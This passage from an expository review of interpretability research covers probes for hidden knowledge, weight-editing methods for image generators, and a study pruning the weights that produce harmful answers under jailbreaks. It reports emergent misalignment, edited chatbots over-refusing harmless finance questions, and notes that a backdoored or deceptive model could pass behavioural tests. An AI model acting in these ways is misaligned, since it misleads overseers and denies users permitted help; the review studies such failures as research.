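Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran a control of this kind on a different task, in which a model judges whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a probe had an AUC of 0.962 when the model saw the premises and 0.817 when it saw only the conclusion, so much of the signal, but not all, came from the conclusion's wording. When valid and invalid conclusions differed only in who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.915 with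 the premises and 0.592 without them.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden?

Villuri and colleagues mainly dispute that such knowledge is hidden. Their small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887. "Yes" always had the higher logit, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Counting an answer as "yes" only when the gap was larger raised accuracy to 81%, without access to hidden states. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the logit gap's.

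They conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits but is obscured by a badly placed threshold. This explains the results on their own task well, but it can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. AUC also depends only on order, so a new threshold wouldn't close the gap on Winobias between the probe and asking Mistral-7b-instruct whether its answer was true.

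Their criticism applies more strongly to comparisons between a probe and the model's final answer, such as the test with 30 samples, than to *Inside-Out*. It still matters for *Inside-Out* because the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external method, and the study tried three. A better external method could shrink the gap further.

A model's hidden states may also reveal little about whether it will answer correctly that another model's states don't. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, including Belinkov (2026), tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. The other model's states usually worked about as well. One reason is that models tend to succeed on the same questions. On factual datasets, two models agreed about 80%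 of the time, so signs that one would succeed also predicted success for the other.

When Ashuach and colleagues considered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This suggests that most of the signal available before a model answers reflects the question's difficulty. The finding applies less to *Inside-Out*, where the probe takes a question together with a candidate answer and has to rank several answers to the same question.

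### Truth or familiarity?

A probe might also respond to how familiar something is to the model rather than to whether it is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mostly reflect familiarity. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago is probably drawing on a strong association between the two names, while one that invents a birthplace for someone obscure has no such association to draw on.

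To separate these errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the text and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. A probe distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93 for Llama-3-8B and 0.92 for Mistral-7B. For associated errors, the AUCs were 0.69 and 0.63.

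This may be why consistent errors on TriviaQA were hard to predict. A strong but misleading association is likely to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, and the model's internal states may look much like those during successful recall. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

But familiarity doesn't explain everything. For associated errors, the probability of the answer had an AUC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.46 for Mistral, so the probes still detected something that this probability did not capture. Cheang and colleagues also read this hidden state only at the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset. If the probe in *Inside-Out* simply gave higher scores to familiar answers, it would be odd for it to rank first so many answers that the model never generated in 1,000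 attempts.

The word "know" is therefore defensible in Gekhman and colleagues' narrow sense, the ability to rank answers correctly. A model that knows something in this sense may not use that information when it answers, and may not be able to report it if asked.

### Why a model might give the wrong answer anyway

Orgad and colleagues conjecture that mechanisms that favour likely answers may override those that favour truthful ones, because language models learn to predict likely text, and likely text isn't always true. They did not test this.

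In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation, that words in the question activate competing associations from training. In their example, the model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was on the Warner Bros. Records label but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, possibly because it associates the label more strongly with his name.

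They tested part of this account by training three models further on invented facts about fictional people, varying how often one fact appeared. The more often a fact about a person appeared, the more a question mentioning it pushed the model towards that person. The effect was large in Ministral-3, where the measured preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564, and small in Llama-3.2, where it rose from 0.002 to 0.064. This supports the idea that frequency in the training text can pull a model towards an answer, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for truthfulness that this pull overrides. Strong associations were also about as common behind correct answers as behind wrong ones, so an error seems to depend on which association is stronger in a particular question.

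If a model encodes the right answer but does not give it, a different question might bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this without probes on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

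GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model needed to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four tests for knowledge. The original passage may also have helped a model guess. Still, the models produced these facts themselves, so a probe could not have supplied them.

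Across the 13 models in the study, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states. They didn't test this on the questions from *Inside-Out*, where the models had to reply with just a name.

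## Using internal findings to edit models and make them safer

In parallel work, Orgad used findings about where models process information to change the models' weights, first in image generators and later in chatbots. Changing the weights alters what a model does, whereas a probe only reads its hidden states.

### Changing what an image generator draws by default

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has two main parts. The text encoder is a language model that turns each token of the prompt into a hidden state. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Cross-attention layers connect the two. In each layer, one matrix turns each token's hidden state into a "key" and another turns it into a "value". The keys determine how much each token affects each part of the image, and the values determine what the token contributes.

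Most prompts leave out many details, and a text-to-image model fills them in with patterns from its training data. A prompt for roses produces red ones, and only 4% of Stable Diffusion's images of a CEO show a woman. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced TIME in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to change such defaults. TIME is a form of model editing, which changes chosen weights directly instead of retraining the model.

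1. The user supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses".
2. The text encoder processes both. TIME pairs up the tokens that the prompts share and discards the hidden state for "blue". The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the hidden state for "roses" in the second prompt already reflects the colour.
3. TIME changes the key and value matrices so that the plain "roses" produces nearly the same keys and values as the blue ones.

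For a key matrix $W$, the edited matrix $W'$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i} \|W'c_i - k_i^*\|^2 + \lambda \|W' - W\|^2$$

where $c_i$ is the hidden state of a token in the source prompt and $k_i^*$ is the key that the original matrix gives to the same token in the destination prompt. The first term rewards a successful edit, and the second penalises any change to the matrix. A larger $\lambda$ makes the edit more cautious. The value matrix has the same objective with values in place of keys. The minimum has an exact formula, so no training is necessary:

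$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i k_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Suppose every quantity is a single number. The original weight is 2, and the hidden state for "roses" is 1 in the source prompt and 1.5 in the destination prompt. The target key is then 2 × 1.5 = 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new weight is (0.1 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (0.1 + 1), or about 2.91, so plain "roses" now gives a key close to the target. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weight is 2.5, which gives a key of 2.5, halfway between the old key of 2 and the target of 3.

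Each edit takes about 0.4 seconds and changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, each with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring ones that should not. For example, after an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", a puppy should be green but a cat should not. They used an image classifier to evaluate the results.

| Share of images | Unedited model | TIME | Unedited model, attribute stated in prompt |
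|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt shows the change | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts show the change | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Neighbouring prompts don't show it | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edits barely changed overall image quality, but they did affect images for neighbouring prompts. The share of these images that the classifier judged unaffected fell by 22 percentage points. When the researchers applied 82 edits at once, the share fell to 47%.

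Spillover also made it harder to reduce gender bias, the subject of Orgad's first papers. For each of 35 professions, the researchers measured how far the share of women in the images was from 50%, on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (all one gender). Editing each profession separately, with its own $\lambda$, cut the average from 0.57 to 0.28. Some edits overshot. For example, the share of women among teachers fell from 85% to 35%. Editing all the professions together reduced the average only to 0.48, partly because the edit for one profession affected others. An edit that produced more female software developers also produced more female CEOs.

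### Many edits at once

The one-number example shows why an edit aimed at one word can affect others. All words share the same weight, so raising it for "roses" raises it for "poppies" too. Real hidden states have many dimensions, so a matrix can change its output for one word and keep it almost fixed for another, as long as their hidden states differ enough. But TIME's penalty doesn't specify which words to protect.

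Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced that penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. With $E$ as the set of concepts to edit and $P$ as the set to preserve, the new matrix minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

This also has an exact solution. The target $v_i^*$ determines what the edit does. Erasing an artist's style uses the output for a generic word such as "art" as the target, and moderating nudity uses the output for an empty prompt.

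To reduce bias, the method sets the target for a profession to its old output plus adjustable amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female". It generates sample images, measures the gender ratio, adjusts the amounts and edits again. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, the method adds it to the preserved list so that later edits don't undo the result. The table gives the deviation from an even gender split, averaged over the 35 professions.

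| Method | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 0.67 |
| TIME | 0.44 |
| TIME with preserved concepts | 0.31 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.22 |

Preserving concepts therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement over TIME, and the rest presumably comes from the repeated adjustment. The same kind of classifier, CLIP, both guided the adjustment and scored the result, so the scores could miss any systematic error in how it judges gender. Balancing professions still leaves other words biased. "A person" produced 50% men, while "a successful person" produced 88%.

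The method could erase 100 artists' styles with little damage to other images. At 500, image quality collapsed, and the standard measure of distance from real photographs rose from 14 to 72. Erasing a style redirects the artist's name and leaves the rest of the diffusion model unchanged. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. *PIU* (2026), a study of removing individual people from a face generator, describes it as one of the strongest and most established methods of its kind.

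### Inside the text encoder

TIME and Unified Concept Editing do not change the text encoder. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits one of its layers to update facts, for example so that "the President of the United States" produces Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. On TIME's test set, 88% of images for related prompts showed the change, compared with 64% for TIME, with slightly less effect on prompts that should have stayed the same. But editing one facial feature could make the face look like someone else's.

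Two other studies examined what the encoder computes. In *Diffusion Lens* (2024), Toker, Orgad and colleagues fed hidden states from the encoder's intermediate layers to the diffusion model and looked at the resulting images. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly did not appear until the upper layers. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) later adapted the idea to models that process images.

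*Padding Tone* (2025), which Orgad co-wrote, examined the meaningless tokens that fill a short prompt up to a fixed length. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL effectively ignore them, but in two models whose text encoders were trained for image generation, the padding alone can produce an image matching the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the padding carries nothing useful at first, but the diffusion process stores information there while making the image.

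### The weights behind harmful answers

Safety training teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get around the refusals with techniques called jailbreaks. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) investigates which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. The main tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

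1. They collected harmful answers from a version of each model whose safeguards they had disabled. For every weight, they estimated how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero. (The estimate multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss, which measures how the answer's probability responds to a small change in that weight.)
2. They scored every weight in a similar way for its importance to 412 harmless instructions and answers.
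3. They set to zero the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except for those that also mattered for harmless ones.

This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. A classifier then scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how useful the details were. The scores fell sharply in all three models under every jailbreak in the main tests. When choosing how many weights to remove, the researchers aimed for a score below 0.1 on separate validation data. Where they couldn't reach it, they took the lowest score at which the model lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy on trivia.

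Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect, nor did removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones. The method also failed to isolate factual knowledge, because removing the weights behind trivia answers damaged the model's other abilities. So the result for harmful answers is not one the method would produce for every ability.

The weights were also partly shared between types of harm. Removing the weights identified from malware requests alone reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded prompts that belonged to both the pruning and testing categories, so the effect was not just due to overlap between the datasets.

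Safety training seems to create much of this separation. In models without it, reducing harmful answers usually did more damage to general ability. The researchers also followed OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. Early on, the method worked mostly by making the model refuse more. The method could impair harmful answers beyond that only once the model reached the stage where it learned to prefer good answers to bad ones. Later checkpoints have also had more training overall, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this from the effect of safety training without a controlled experiment.

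The edited models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the dangers. This resembles the hidden knowledge in Orgad's work on errors, where a model also has information that it doesn't use in its answers. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to write harmful answers, which confirms that most of the knowledge was still there.

That is also the main reason the method would make a weak defence, especially for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The edit also reduced the models' general ability, most of all in following instructions, and made them refuse too often, including on harmless questions about personal finance. As with TIME, the damage was greatest close to the target, since chatbots learn to refuse some kinds of financial advice. "I don't sell this as a defense against jailbreaks," Orgad said in a talk in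 February 2026, but added that it could be the beginning of one.

### Emergent misalignment

The study is also relevant to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice might propose abolishing free speech when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

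Orgad and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, and found the weights that mattered most for the resulting answers. They then removed those weights from the original model and repeated the training. The model still learned the narrow behaviour, but it gave misaligned answers on other subjects less often in every condition. In most cases, removing the weights found with one subject also reduced the problem after training on another.

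Removing the weights for harmful answers had no such effect, so the two problems seem to depend on different weights. The remedy also requires developers to know roughly what kind of bad training data to expect, so it would be harder to use against a problem they discover only after training.

### When is interpretability useful?

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by what people can do with it. They call research actionable if its insights guide actions with a goal outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight, such as changing a model's weights or overriding its answer.

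They rate actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action. A claim that findings "could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and a method with implementation details is near the top. Validation is how well the research shows that the action works. A study that proposes an exact change to how a model is trained but never tries it is concrete but not validated.

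TIME, ReFACT and Unified Concept Editing are among the paper's examples of work that is high on both. The paper also presents detecting errors from hidden states as a way to decide when to trust an answer, although such detectors are unreliable on tasks unlike their training data. The harmful-response study is harder to place because it specifies and tests an intervention, but as a way to understand models rather than as something to deploy.

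Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and not only with one another. Such comparisons have had mixed results. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering what a language model writes.

TIME's results also look less impressive when compared with changing the prompt. Stating the attribute in the prompt worked better on every measure in the first table, and randomly adding "male" or "female" reduced the gender deviation to 0.14, half of TIME's figure. Editing is still useful when the provider can't rewrite every prompt sensibly. After TIME had balanced the images for "physician", "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women, whereas adding a random gender would sometimes make the prompt specify a pregnant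 man. TIME also did better than fine-tuning the text encoder, though that comparison used only eight edits.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with Orgad among its many authors, compares interpretability methods. One part tests how well they find a circuit, the subset of a model's components that carries out a task. In a simple case, the full model prefers one answer to another by 4 points, and a model with every component disabled shows no preference. If the circuit alone produces a preference of 3 points, its faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, so a method can't score well just by including most of the model.

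The other part tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular concept. One method tested is the sparse autoencoder, a popular technique that rewrites a hidden state as a large set of features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. These features were no better for this than the raw numbers in the hidden state. A method that learns from examples of the concept did best. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress. But the benchmark doesn't include prompting or fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the best interpretability methods are worth using instead.

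### Does alignment require interpretability?

The position paper's strongest claim is that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. Alignment concerns what a model is optimizing for, and a model with a hidden backdoor or a capacity for deception could pass every behavioural test. Orgad and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand how a model makes decisions.

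This is a good argument that behavioural tests are not enough, but it doesn't show that interpretability can do what those tests can't. The same paper describes verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even for models with public weights. For example, the harmful-response study identified weights that the models needed for harmful answers, but removing them did not guarantee that a model would stay safe, because further training could restore the behaviour.

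The paper also responds to three objections to its broader argument. The first is that interpretability is basic science, and that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. David Bau, who co-wrote Unified Concept Editing, made this case in 2025. Orgad and colleagues largely agree. They want the field to track practical value, but don't require every study to have an immediate use. Such a requirement might have discouraged research like Diffusion Lens.

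Others argue that safety is the only use that matters, and that insights that make models more capable could do harm. Orgad and colleagues reply that the goal should be to serve the people who use AI, which includes safety and performance. This explains their preference but doesn't address the concern, because a method that improves performance could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

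The last objection is that interpretability may never beat simpler methods by enough to justify the effort. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence. They reply that the field is young, that some of its methods are already useful, and that routine comparison with non-interpretability methods would help reduce doubts. Such comparisons could also confirm those doubts, as AxBench did for many steering methods.
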